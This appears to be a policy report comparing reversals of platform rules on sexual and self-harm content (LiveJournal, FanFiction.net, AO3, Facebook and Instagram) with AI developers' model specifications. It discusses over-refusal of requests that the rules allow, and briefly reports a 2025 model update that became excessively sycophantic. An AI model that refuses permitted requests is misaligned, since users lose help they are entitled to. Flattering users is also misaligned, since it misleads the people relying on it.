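# Reversals of social media rules on sexual and self-harm content, and what they predict for AI model specifications

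## How platforms and AI developers write and enforce content rules

Content rules set out what people may post, see or request on an online service. Social media platforms publish theirs as content policies, which usually forbid much that the law allows. AI developers publish a similar document, the model specification, which describes how a model should behave and which they use to guide training and evaluation. Both documents cover sexual content and self-harm, and companies have changed their positions on both subjects, sometimes more than once. The blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content in 2018 and partly reversed the ban in 2022. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a setting that would let adults receive erotica and then shelved it.

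In this report, a policy reversal is a change that undoes all or part of an earlier or publicly announced rule. It can move toward a ban or away from one. Its trigger is the event or pressure that immediately precedes it. The pressure often comes from a gatekeeper, a company such as an app store or card network that the service depends on and that can cut it off. Platforms have been reversing their policies since at least 2007, while AI developers have done so for only a few years. The platforms' longer record might help predict how long an AI rule will last, how much legitimate content it will block and where users will go, depending on how similar the two systems of rules are.

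### From a written policy to a removed post

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a life-drawing class to a platform that bans nudity but exempts art. The photograph normally goes up without waiting for an editor. It can then come to the company's attention through another user, who reports it, or through a classifier, a program that scores content by how likely it is to break a rule. (For images that investigators have already identified as child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, platforms can compare digital fingerprints, which requires no judgment about what a picture shows.)

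The company decides what happens at each score. It might remove everything above 0.95 automatically, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. The reviewer compares the photograph with the policy and can delete the post, put it behind an age gate, add a warning screen, or quietly reduce how often the platform recommends it. Most large platforms let the user appeal, and they sometimes restore the post after a second review.

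If the classifier or the reviewer marks the photograph of the drawing class as pornography, that is a false positive. If the platform then removes or hides the photograph, that is over-removal, the loss of content that the platform's own rules allow. Much of this process is now automated. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms were rapidly adopting automated moderation a month into the COVID-19 pandemic. Platforms now also use language models of the kind behind chatbots, and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes research toward guidance on their use. The Board reviews moderation decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

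### From a written specification to a model's reply

A new sentence in a model specification does not change the model until the developer trains the model to follow it. Developers typically do this by showing the model examples of good replies, grading the replies it produces and adjusting it to make the better ones more likely. The rule then exists in the model only as a tendency to answer some requests and decline others.

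Developers also build controls outside the model. Separate classifiers can screen a request before the model answers it, or the reply before the user sees it. Account-level controls depend on who is asking. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give under-18s less practical information about weapons (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Developers can also penalize accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) lists warnings, temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal for users who seek CSAM. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) also describes a detection tool and messages that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help.

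A developer can change a filter or an account setting without retraining the model. So users and outside researchers cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter or an account restriction.

### Hard rules and defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first version of its specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024. Its central device is a chain of command, a ranking of instructions that tells the model which one to follow when two conflict. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) used five levels of authority:

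- Root rules hold everywhere. Nobody can override them in a conversation, OpenAI included.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by characteristics of the user such as age. Developers and users cannot override them.
- Developer instructions come from businesses and programmers who build on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation. Some of the Spec's own defaults sit at this level, and a user can override them by asking explicitly.
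- Guidelines are the weakest. Context alone can displace them: a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) groups root and system rules as "hard rules" and treats most other rules as defaults, which are best guesses at what people want when they have not said. For example, a hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb, but the model can insult a user who asks for it in fun because the policy against abuse is a default.

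The grouping hides how much more easily OpenAI can reverse a system rule than a root rule. Users can't override a system rule, but OpenAI can lift it for some of them, such as verified adults, by sending the model a system message instead of rewriting the Spec. To relax a root rule, OpenAI has to change the published text or the detailed policies behind it.

OpenAI reorganized its whole Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Even so, most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and judges the chain of command fundamentally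 unchanged. He notes that OpenAI now explains the purpose of root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and legal violations, which he thinks is a bad change.

### Why the model and the text differ

The Model Spec is partly a description and partly a target. OpenAI usually aims it somewhere between zero and three months ahead of the models' present behavior, and gives four reasons why its models do not fully match it:

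- Training may not have caught up with the latest revision.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug.
- No training process can cover every situation that real users produce.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new setting.

Only the first of these is an ordinary delay. The other three can persist however long the company waits, so "zero to three months" describes how far ahead OpenAI tries to write, not when the gap will close. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in the 2025 Spec, in March 2026 and with the October 2026 rewrite, when it also said it was exploring new training methods (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of whether models adhere to their developers' published specifications,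 also reports significant gaps and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic.

A model's behavior can also change before its written rules do. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work, which involved more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80 percent. The next version of the Model Spec is dated October 27. Measuring how long an AI rule lasted therefore requires two sets of dates, one for the text and one for the model's behavior.

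### Where three developers draw the lines

Sexual content involving minors is the only category of content that OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec prohibits the model from producing under any circumstances, and the ban sits at root level. It covers fiction, though the model may discuss the subject non-graphically in educational settings. Mowshowitz found that the Spec's "red-line" principles, which rule out using OpenAI's models to create CSAM, were unchanged in 2026.

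The rule against erotica for adults ranked lower, at system level, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts. OpenAI gave the example of a request for a steamy story about two people on a train. The approved reply is a story that keeps the tension but omits explicit detail. The Spec also calls for a factual answer to a factual question about intercourse and marks a refusal as a violation. This is a written standard for over-refusal, a model's refusal of a request that its own rules allow. On self-harm, OpenAI cited a request for self-harm instructions as an example of a harmful instruction, to which the model's general duty to obey users may not apply.

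Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its content rules in two documents. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on character and judgment than on rules, a contrast with OpenAI that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. It still includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, one of which is on generating CSAM. The second document, Anthropic's usage policy, is a contract with customers. The version that took effect in September 2025 bans sexually explicit content in general, as well as content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm.

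xAI, the developer of Grok, issued a far shorter acceptable use policy in January 2025. It bans the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of real people, but has no general ban on erotica about fictional adults. It covers self-harm under a broad clause against promoting critical harm to human life, including the user's own. xAI added restrictions on Grok's sexual content in 2026.

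All three companies completely ban sexual content involving children. They differ on sexual content about consenting fictional adults, for which OpenAI had set its rule at the level of authority it can most easily change.

### The arithmetic of wrong flags

A program or person has to apply every content rule to a very large number of items, most of which don't break it. Even a good classifier therefore makes a surprising number of mistakes.

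If 1 percent of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, there are 10,000 violating posts and 990,000 permitted ones. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the permitted posts would flag 9,500 posts correctly and 19,800 incorrectly. About 68 percent of its 29,300 flags would therefore be wrong.

In general, if p is the prevalence (the share of posts that violate the rule), c the share of violations caught and f the share of permitted posts flagged, then

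share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The answer depends heavily on p. With the same classifier and the same million posts:

| Posts that break the rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

From row to row, the number of wrong flags barely changes, while the number of correct ones falls sharply as violations become rare. A ban that works therefore raises the share of flags that are wrong. If it drives most violators away and prevalence falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the platform still flags nearly as many innocent posts as before, and 19 in 20 flags are now wrong.

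The rule blocks 2 percent of legitimate content, not 32 percent, and less if human reviewers restore some of the posts. But the burden can still fall heavily on a few people, because wrong flags cluster on content that resembles the banned kind, such as art, sex education or talk about recovery from self-harm. Suppose half of the 19,800 wrong flags land on communities that together produced 20,000 permitted posts. Those communities would have almost half of their permitted posts flagged, compared with about 1 percent for everyone else.

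A company can reduce wrong flags by requiring a higher score before it acts, but it will then miss more violations. If 1 percent of posts break a rule, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.11 percent for 90 percent of flags to be correct while the system still catches 95 percent of violations. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot filter that checks requests or replies instead of posts.

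Real values for c and f are hard to find. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, York and McSherry (2026) cite one error statistic for Meta's terrorist-content detection algorithms, which comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. In child safety, platforms have relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. OpenAI published evaluation details with its own image classifier in November 2026. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed this as a rare move in a field with very little transparency.

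### Where the comparison could break

AI developers find it harder than platforms to disclaim responsibility for a sexual story or a dangerous answer, because their own models write it, while platforms host what other people made. Developers may therefore come under pressure to restrict such content sooner. Their models can also write a milder story instead of an explicit one, as in OpenAI's train example, whereas platform moderators cannot rewrite a user's story. Counts of removals and counts of refusals are therefore not fully comparable.

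Social media posts are also mostly public, while chatbot conversations are mostly private. Strangers can report a post, journalists can find it, and users whose posts are removed can find one another and organize. Usually nobody outside a chatbot conversation can report it, so developers rely more on training and automated monitoring to enforce their rules. Mistaken refusals are also less visible, so public protest may do less to reverse AI rules than it did to reverse platform rules, at least until someone collects the refusals and publishes them.

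When a platform bans a category of content, it may delete years of users' work, along with the comments and links around it, and a later policy change cannot always restore them. When an AI developer tightens a rule, future replies change but old conversations usually remain. This makes AI rules easier to reverse, which is a reason to expect them to change more often than platform rules did. Users can still lose something they value, particularly if they had grown attached to the way a companion chatbot talked to them.

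Social media users can appeal when a platform removes a post, and the posts it restores give a rough, incomplete measure of its errors. An ordinary chatbot refusal has no appeal process. Users instead rephrase the request, open a new conversation or try a competitor. Some who rephrase are clarifying a legitimate request while others are circumventing the restriction, and the developer may not be able to tell them apart from the logs. An account suspension is more like a post removal, because the user knows it has happened and has a specific decision to dispute.

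Social media companies and AI developers are more alike in the outside pressure they face. An AI company that sells subscriptions through a phone app deals with the same app stores and card networks as a social media company, and answers to many of the same regulators.

### Rules that never made the news

Studying reversals alone can't show how often rules are reversed, and this would be true even if platforms and AI models were identical. Reversals get more study than rules that last, because a rule that stays in place for twenty years produces few headlines and no before-and-after comparison. If companies reverse 10 of 100 content rules, someone who examines only those 10 will learn a lot about what triggered the reversals and what happened to users. But every rule they examine will have been reversed, so they can't tell that the true rate is 10 percent.

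YouTube, by contrast, opened in 2005 and has banned pornography since its early years, through its purchase by Google, several changes of leadership and enormous growth. People have argued over the boundaries of its exceptions for purposes such as education and art, but the main rule has not changed. One plausible reason is that the ban suited advertisers, who provided most of YouTube's income and mostly do not want their products beside pornography. YouTube also never built a large community around adult content that a ban would have expelled, whereas Tumblr had one when it imposed its ban in 2018. Two companies are too few to establish that these factors make a rule last, but they are reason to ask of any AI rule whose business it suits and who already relies on the content it forbids.

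## LiveJournal, 2007: deleted fan fiction and the archive its writers built

LiveJournal was a blogging site with about 13 million journals in the mid-2000s. Many fans used it to post fan fiction (stories about characters from existing books, films and television series), some of it sexually explicit. In late May 2007, the site suspended about 500 journals, many of them containing fiction, while trying to remove material that promoted child sexual abuse. This is the platform case closest to AI-written erotica because the disputed material was text and most of it was fictional.

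### A campaign aimed at advertisers

A campaign by Warriors for Innocence, a group that said it tracked sites promoting pedophilia, prompted the deletions. In Online Fandom's *Fanfic trouble at Live Journal* (2007), the writer and LiveJournal user Madeline Ashby said that the group had complained to companies that advertised on the site. A commenter added that LiveJournal had ignored the group until it threatened to contact advertisers. LiveJournal named the group among the activists who prompted the deletions, according to CNET's first report, excerpted in Daily Kos' *CNET reports on mass deletion of people's stories at Live Journal*, but the detail about advertisers comes from users.

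Barak Berkowitz, chief executive of LiveJournal's owner Six Apart, acknowledged that no law required the suspensions and described them as part of an effort to set standards. Legal experts told CNET that LiveJournal was clearly not liable for its users' fictional stories.

The written rules had not changed either. Warriors for Innocence claimed that LiveJournal had revised its terms of service, but Loo (2007), in *Shota Community, Other LiveJournal Accounts Suspended*, compared the terms with the April 2006 version and found no change on sexual content. The company had changed how it read and enforced them. Someone who dated LiveJournal's policy changes by the text alone would miss this one, and someone who relies on the date of a model specification can likewise miss a change in the model.

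### Listed interests as evidence

LiveJournal users could list their interests on their profiles, and other users could find them through those lists. According to Ashby, Warriors for Innocence argued that the terms of service gave LiveJournal a mandate to remove any journal that listed "incest" or similar words as interests. She said Berkowitz defended the approach by claiming that being interested in a topic means liking it, and she replied that historians are interested in the Holocaust without liking it.

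The interest field was in effect a very crude classifier that checked for a word and ignored the context. It could not distinguish people who promoted abuse from people who had survived it, studied it or written a novel about it. Ashby reported that the suspensions hit journals belonging to survivors of incest and child rape, and that survivors could be at risk even if they listed "therapy" or "activism" beside the offending word. *LiveJournal apologizes for mass deletion* (McCullagh, 2007) described a suspended Spanish-language group that discussed Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. LiveJournal also removed two journals for encouraging illegal behavior, although they belonged to clearly labeled characters in a role-playing game, one of whom had listed "beating people up" as an interest.

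The suspensions affected only 500 of 13 million journals, about one in 26,000, but they were concentrated in a few communities, and suspending a group also took its members' discussions offline. Ashby expected that survivors who appealed would have to let LiveJournal's staff read private entries about their abuse to show that their journals were inoffensive.

### An apology, then a second round

Berkowitz defended the removals on May 30 and apologized on May 31, writing, "Well, we really screwed this one up." Staff then reviewed the journals by hand and restored many of them. *LiveJournal Admits Errors in Suspensions, Offers Fixes* (Loo, 2007) reports that they also asked some users to reword profiles that seemed to encourage illegal activity. The restored groups included one for Harry Potter erotica and one for fictional stories about incest, so LiveJournal had removed explicit fiction that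 it was willing to host. It could restore the journals because it had suspended them rather than deleted them, according to its statement quoted in *LiveJournal Apologizes and Notes Catch-22* (2007). Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says only that "many" were restored, which is too vague to give an error rate.

The protest grew quickly. A LiveJournal group called "fandom_counts", which served as a petition, had 29,423 members by the evening of the apology.

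Berkowitz apologized for how the company had carried out the deletions but still defended their aim. He wrote that some journals used "a thin veneer of fictional or academic interest" to promote abuse, and admitted that they were often very hard to tell apart from real fiction. Ashby noted that Berkowitz never defined what the company considered appropriate. Fans therefore got their journals back without knowing what content was allowed.

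In August, LiveJournal removed more journals. Users called the two rounds Strikethrough and Boldthrough, after how the site displayed the removed accounts' names. In Fanlore's *All this leaving tumblr talk is making me hark back*, a fan recalls that the first serious talk of leaving came after the August round. The alternatives were poor because one rival was invitation-only and another kept breaking down. Six Apart sold LiveJournal to the Russian company SUP that December. Some users came to believe the deletions were a clean-up before the sale, but the main evidence for this is the timing.

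### FanFiction.net's lasting ban

Fan writers had faced a similar purge before. On September 12, 2002, FanFiction.net, then a leading archive of fan fiction, banned stories with its most explicit rating, NC-17. In the announcement, reproduced in Fanlore's *FanFiction.Net's NC-17 Purges*, the site's founder, Xing Li, wrote that explicit stories were a very small part of the site but had generated almost all of the past year's complaints. He conceded that "innocent writers will be affected", gave them a month's notice and offered a tool for backing up their work. A petition against the ban collected 23,453 signatures, but Li did not reverse it.

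The site enforced the rule unevenly. In late May 2012 it began a wave of deletions that removed about 62,000 stories, and on June 4 it pointed out in a notice that the policy dated from 2002. Some writers had posted explicit work there for years without trouble, so the deletions felt to them like a new ban.

### An archive that labels instead of removing

The proposal for a fan-owned archive came slightly before the LiveJournal suspensions and had a different cause. techyes' *Archive of Our Own’s 15-year journey from blog post to fanfiction powerhouse* traces it to a May 2007 LiveJournal post by the novelist Naomi Novik, who feared that a new commercial site, FanLib, would exploit fans' work. The deletions gave fans a second reason to own the servers. They founded the Archive of Our Own (AO3) in 2008 and opened it for public testing in 2009. Volunteers run it through a nonprofit, the Organization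 for Transformative Works, which also runs Fanlore.

AO3's *Content Policy* states that the archive will not remove content for being offensive unless it breaks some other rule. Instead, writers must choose a rating and warnings, which cover subjects such as underage sex. Writers who don't want to give details must choose a non-specific label, such as "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings". A story with that label could contain anything the warnings cover. Readers can filter out any rating or warning, including the non-specific ones.

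As a result, AO3's volunteers mostly have to decide whether a story's label is adequate, whereas LiveJournal's staff had to decide whether a story about abuse was promoting it. If the label is inadequate, the volunteers can add a non-specific one or tell the writer to fix it, so a mistake usually changes a story's label and doesn't get the story removed. AO3 does not screen work before it is posted, and people, not software, review every report. *Archive Of Our Own Isn’t Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus* (Parrish, 2026) quotes AO3's assurance that mass reporting will not bring down works that break no rule.

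AO3 bans some things, including harassment, plagiarism, advertising and sexual images of real children. It also lets its volunteers remove every realistic image of a person, of any age, from a story with underage sexual content. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* explains that the archive wanted a guideline it could apply uniformly, without subjective judgment. Written stories and drawings on the same subject stay up if they carry the right warning, because they are generally legal in the United States. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits sexual content about minors even in fiction, so it has no counterpart to this rule, which is AO3's most contested. AO3 is still a precedent for AI erotica about adults.

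The central rule appears to have held since the archive opened. When the nonprofit rewrote the terms of service in 2024, AO3 (2024) told users that any fanwork allowed before was still allowed. The nonprofit renamed the "Underage" warning "Underage Sex", took public comments for two weeks and put the new text to a vote of its board. Six months later, AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) restated that writers may post works with any rating and on any fictional topic, as long as they give basic information about the content.

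### Where the writers went, and what they lost

*Moving Across Lands* (Fiesler and Dym, 2020) provides the best evidence on the move. Fiesler and Dym interviewed 28 AO3 users, whom they began recruiting in 2015, and used the interviews to design a survey that they ran in early 2018. They kept 1,886 responses, all from adults with at least ten years in fandom. The survey asked which platforms people had used and when, why they had joined and left each one, and what problems they had when moving.

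For most platforms, the most common reason people left was that another site was better. LiveJournal was the notable exception, as most people who left it cited its policies. Policy also drew people to its replacements. Of those who joined AO3, 65 percent gave the site's values as a reason, as did 63 percent of those who joined Dreamwidth, a journal site that also grew partly out of the LiveJournal disputes.

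LiveJournal made most of its policy changes in 2007, but use among the respondents did not noticeably fall until 2010 or 2011. Fiesler and Dym conclude that a lack of good alternatives was a large part of the reason for the delay. One interviewee described friends who refused to move until their whole network did. When people did move, they needed two sites to replace LiveJournal, and many used AO3 to store stories and Tumblr to talk about them. Only 20 percent of LiveJournal users deleted their accounts.

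The survey also asked about the costs of moving between fan platforms in general, not only from LiveJournal:

| Problem | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| People lost track of each other | 1,518 |
| The community lost members | 1,207 |
| Content disappeared | 1,141 |
| Norms or values changed | 1,092 |
| Fitting into a new community was hard | 1,066 |
| Learning a new platform was hard | 814 |

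The two most common problems were about people, and lost stories ranked lower. These figures probably understate the damage, because the survey mostly reached people who were still active in fandom and would have missed many who had left. It also relied on memories, some more than ten years old. One respondent wrote that LiveJournal "never apologized", although its chief executive had apologized within two days. The apology evidently did little for that user's trust, but the mistake also shows that the reasons people remember are not always reliable.

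Later moves support the point about alternatives. When FanFiction.net deleted stories in 2012, AO3 already existed. AO3 gained more than 8,000 accounts and 31,000 works in about a month, compared with 4,000 accounts and 19,000 works in April, and attributed the increase largely to the deletions. But FanFiction.net had deleted some 62,000 stories, so even if all of the roughly 12,000 extra works were reposted deleted stories, most had not reappeared on AO3 by early June. Keisha D (2026) reports in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* that writers began moving to AO3 overnight when the story-sharing site Wattpad tightened its rules on explicit stories in August 2026.

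A person who uses a chatbot to write erotica has even less reason to put off leaving, because their friends don't have to move too. If AI users otherwise behave like fan writers, they will probably leave soon after a ban if a good substitute exists, and otherwise stay and complain.

### Could a company have kept AO3's rules?

One objection to treating AO3 as a model is that it has no advertisers to lose. It is funded by donations, sells nothing, and runs as a website, with no app for an app store to remove. The pressure that reportedly moved LiveJournal would not have worked on it. AO3 makes a similar argument when explaining its rules, saying that commercial sites often welcome fan work while they are growing and prohibit some of it later.

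The objection is largely right about permissive rules, but companies can keep restrictive ones. FanFiction.net, which carries advertising, has kept its ban on explicit stories since 2002, despite two large petitions. AO3 allows such stories, and both archives have had stable rules for well over a decade. In each case the rule suits the site's funders. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all sell access to their models, so AO3's record is weak evidence that a permissive rule would last at any of them.

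Apart from its funding, AO3 is also unusual because its founders wrote the rules before the users arrived, so most people who joined wanted those rules. Among more than 1,500 survey respondents who had used AO3, only three had stopped, although the researchers had recruited through networks where AO3 was popular. A company that loosens its rules later already has users, investors and partners who signed up under stricter ones. A single archive of this kind is not enough to separate the effect of the donations from the effect of the founding purpose.

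Nonprofit archives also face pressure to remove stories. *Fandom’s lighthouse in a sea of censorship* (Macy) describes growing calls from fans for AO3 to remove stories that depict racism, abuse or underage characters. AO3 has so far refused. Volunteers run the site, which now holds more than 16 million works. On October 29, 2026, it went offline after a security incident. AO3 first announced 12 hours of maintenance, then said the site would be down for two to four weeks, according to *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026). *The World’s Favorite Fanfiction Website Has Finally Returned* (Parrish, 2026) reported that it was back by November 16. For those two weeks or so, writers who had moved to AO3 to keep their stories safe from deletion could not reach them.

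## Facebook and Instagram: the nudity rule and its exceptions

AO3's volunteers ask whether a story has an adequate label. Facebook's moderators have the harder job of deciding whether a picture of a naked body is acceptable at all. Facebook has never lifted its general ban on nudity, which now also covers Instagram. It has instead added exceptions, often after people objected to particular removals. (The parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

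### Two protests against the written rule

In 2008, Facebook allowed breastfeeding photographs but removed those that showed a nipple or areola. Moderators were applying the rule as written, so the mothers who complained wanted a different rule. That December, some of them protested outside the company's office in Palo Alto, California, while thousands of others posted breastfeeding pictures online. Facebook kept the rule but relaxed its enforcement in 2014, then wrote a clear exception into the fuller community standards that McCarthy (2015) reported in March 2015, more than six years after the protest.

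The second dispute, in 2016, lasted weeks. Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph that a Norwegian writer had posted in a discussion of war photography. It shows a nine-year-old girl, Phan Thi Kim Phuc, running naked and burned from a napalm attack. Facebook also deleted the photograph from the pages of the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. The moderators were again following instructions, this time a ban on nude images of children. Former employees later said that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented.

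Facebook first argued that it could not easily allow one photograph of a nude child and forbid others. It restored the picture on September 9, the day *Aftenposten* printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on its front page. In October, it said it would allow more newsworthy material that otherwise broke its standards, but it kept its ban on child nudity.

Facebook could settle the second dispute by restoring one famous picture, while the mothers wanted it to allow a whole class of photographs from unknown users. That may explain why the second dispute ended sooner as much as the prime minister's involvement does.

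### Two removals that broke Meta's own rules

By October 2020, the nudity rule had an exception for breast cancer awareness. That month, an Instagram user in Brazil posted pictures of breast cancer symptoms, some with visible nipples, under a Portuguese title that explained their purpose. The exception allowed the post, but Facebook's software removed it by mistake, according to the Oversight Board.

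Facebook restored the post after the Board selected the case. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* dates the selection to December 1, which suggests the correction took one to two months. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* reports that Facebook then asked the Board to dismiss the case. The Board refused because it thought the lack of human oversight raised human rights concerns. It ruled against Facebook in January 2021.

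Facebook already had an exception for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board (2021) asked it to state that exception clearly in Instagram's guidelines, which mentioned breast cancer awareness by 2023. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the Board also wanted the software to get better at detecting text on images.

In the other case, a transgender and nonbinary couple in the United States made two Instagram posts, in 2021 and 2022, that showed them bare-chested with their nipples covered. They wrote in the captions that one of them would have surgery to create a flatter chest, and they asked for donations. Human reviewers removed both posts for sexual solicitation.

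The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) explains how Meta could treat a fundraiser as an offer of sex. A post broke the public rule only if it contained both an offer or request for something sexual and a suggestive element, such as a pose. Meta's internal guidance was much broader. It counted a link to a subscription site such as Patreon as an offer, and breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. Meta's nudity rule, however, allowed topless photographs if the nipples were covered.

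Repeated review made the mistake more likely. Three users reported the first photograph and reviewers cleared it, but after a fourth report another reviewer removed it. Reviewers cleared the second photograph twice, then removed it when software flagged it again. If each review has a probability e of wrongly removing a permitted post, and the errors are independent, the chance of removal after n reviews is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 5 percent error rate, the chance is 19 percent after four reviews and 40 percent after ten. People whose posts attract hostile reports therefore lose more permitted content, even if reviewers treat everyone's posts with equal care.

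The couple appealed to Meta, whose reviewers upheld both removals. Meta admitted the errors and restored the posts only after the Board took the cases. The Board gives no removal dates, so the exact delay is unclear.

### What the Board can and cannot change

Meta created the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own process. Five-member panels prepare the decisions, and a majority of the whole Board approves them. Meta must follow a decision to restore or remove a post, and must also assess whether it can apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context. It must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but does not have to follow them. The Board could therefore order Meta to restore the couple's photographs but could not make it rewrite the nudity rule.

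The Board recommended rewriting the rule, which forbade uncovered "female nipples" with certain exceptions. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex, and sometimes their gender identity, from a picture. Meta told reviewers to "default to female" when unsure and apply the stricter rule. The same picture could be forbidden if a woman posted it but permitted if the person identified as nonbinary.

Each exception required reviewers to make further judgments. Internal guidance gave them at least 18 additional factors to consider about nipples and the exceptions, some about surgical scars. Under one factor, "scarring" included the area where breast tissue had been, even if no scar was visible. The Board called the standard unworkable and expected the list of exceptions to keep growing.

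The Oversight Board asked Meta to assess how changing its nudity rule would affect human rights, then set clear criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender. Some members wanted a rule that ignored sex altogether. Others accepted that principle but doubted that Meta could control intimate images shared without consent under such a rule. A third group thought human rights law allowed reasonable distinctions by sex.

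Meta said it would implement the recommendation "in part". In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, it promised to review the policy's human rights effects internally and to make its public rules and its guidance to reviewers agree more closely. It added that it had updated the nudity policy more than 13 times in five years, and that its attempts to recognize medical, artistic and political nudity had produced the lists that the Board found confusing.

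Meta's current policy, *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, still distinguishes by sex. It bans visible female nipples except in breastfeeding or protest, but allows them with restrictions in some other contexts. Medical images get a warning label. Images connected with gender confirmation surgery get a label and are visible only to adults. The rule quoted in the 2023 decision did not mention an adults-only limit for nipples. The same two restrictions apply to nudity in the context of famine, genocide or war crimes. That exception recalls the 2016 dispute, although a separate policy covers child nudity.

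In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80 percent of the Board's recommendations. That figure is a poor measure of how many rules have changed, because it includes recommendations Meta has only promised to explore.

### How many removals were wrong

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers ordinary posts in the EU from January to June 2025, and Meta (2025) published equivalent figures for Instagram:

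| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 2,884,181 | 1,702,347 |
| Share removed by automation | 94% | 92% |
| Appeals | 396,344 | 364,143 |
| Posts restored after appeal | 218,366 | 215,448 |
| Restorations as a share of appeals | 55% | 59% |
| Restorations as a share of removals | 8% | 13% |

The percentages are approximate because some appeals and restorations concern posts that Meta removed before January. Even so, more than half of the appeals succeeded. On Facebook, 12 percent of appeals over hateful conduct succeeded. According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU reversed 30 percent of appealed decisions, counting all platforms and kinds of decision.

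Restorations probably understate the errors considerably, mainly because most people never appeal. Facebook had about 2.5 million more nudity removals than appeals. If those unappealed removals were wrong a tenth as often as the appealed ones, the total error rate would be about 12 percent instead of 8. If they were wrong half as often, it would be 31 percent. The appeal data cannot show which is closer, because people who know their post was within the rules are presumably more likely to appeal.

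Appeals also fail when they should succeed, as the couple's did. Some speech is lost before it reaches the moderation system. ACON, an Australian HIV organization, told the Board that it chose its wording to avoid removals rather than to best reach its audience. A researcher reported that nine of the 12 sexual health organizations she interviewed had suffered from Meta's moderation in this area. A count of departing users would not include these groups, because they had adapted their posts or put up with the losses.

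Errors are even harder to see when a platform hides a post without deleting it. In the same six months, Meta reduced the distribution of 1.85 million Instagram posts under its nudity category, more than it removed, and received 489 complaints about these reductions.

Meta sometimes restores a post because circumstances have changed, so the number of restorations can also overstate its errors. The company cautions that some restored posts were not removed in error, and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. An outside study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins, which the Board cited, found that up to 22 percent of the images of women's bodies that Instagram removed were apparent false positives.

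### Fewer automated removals from January 2025

In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta's moderation had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations and relied more on users to report them. It kept automated detection for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, fraud and similar harms. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) notes that Meta gave no error rates to support the change.

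In May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then switched off some of its least accurate systems, required higher classifier scores before removing content and sometimes added a second review. It reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

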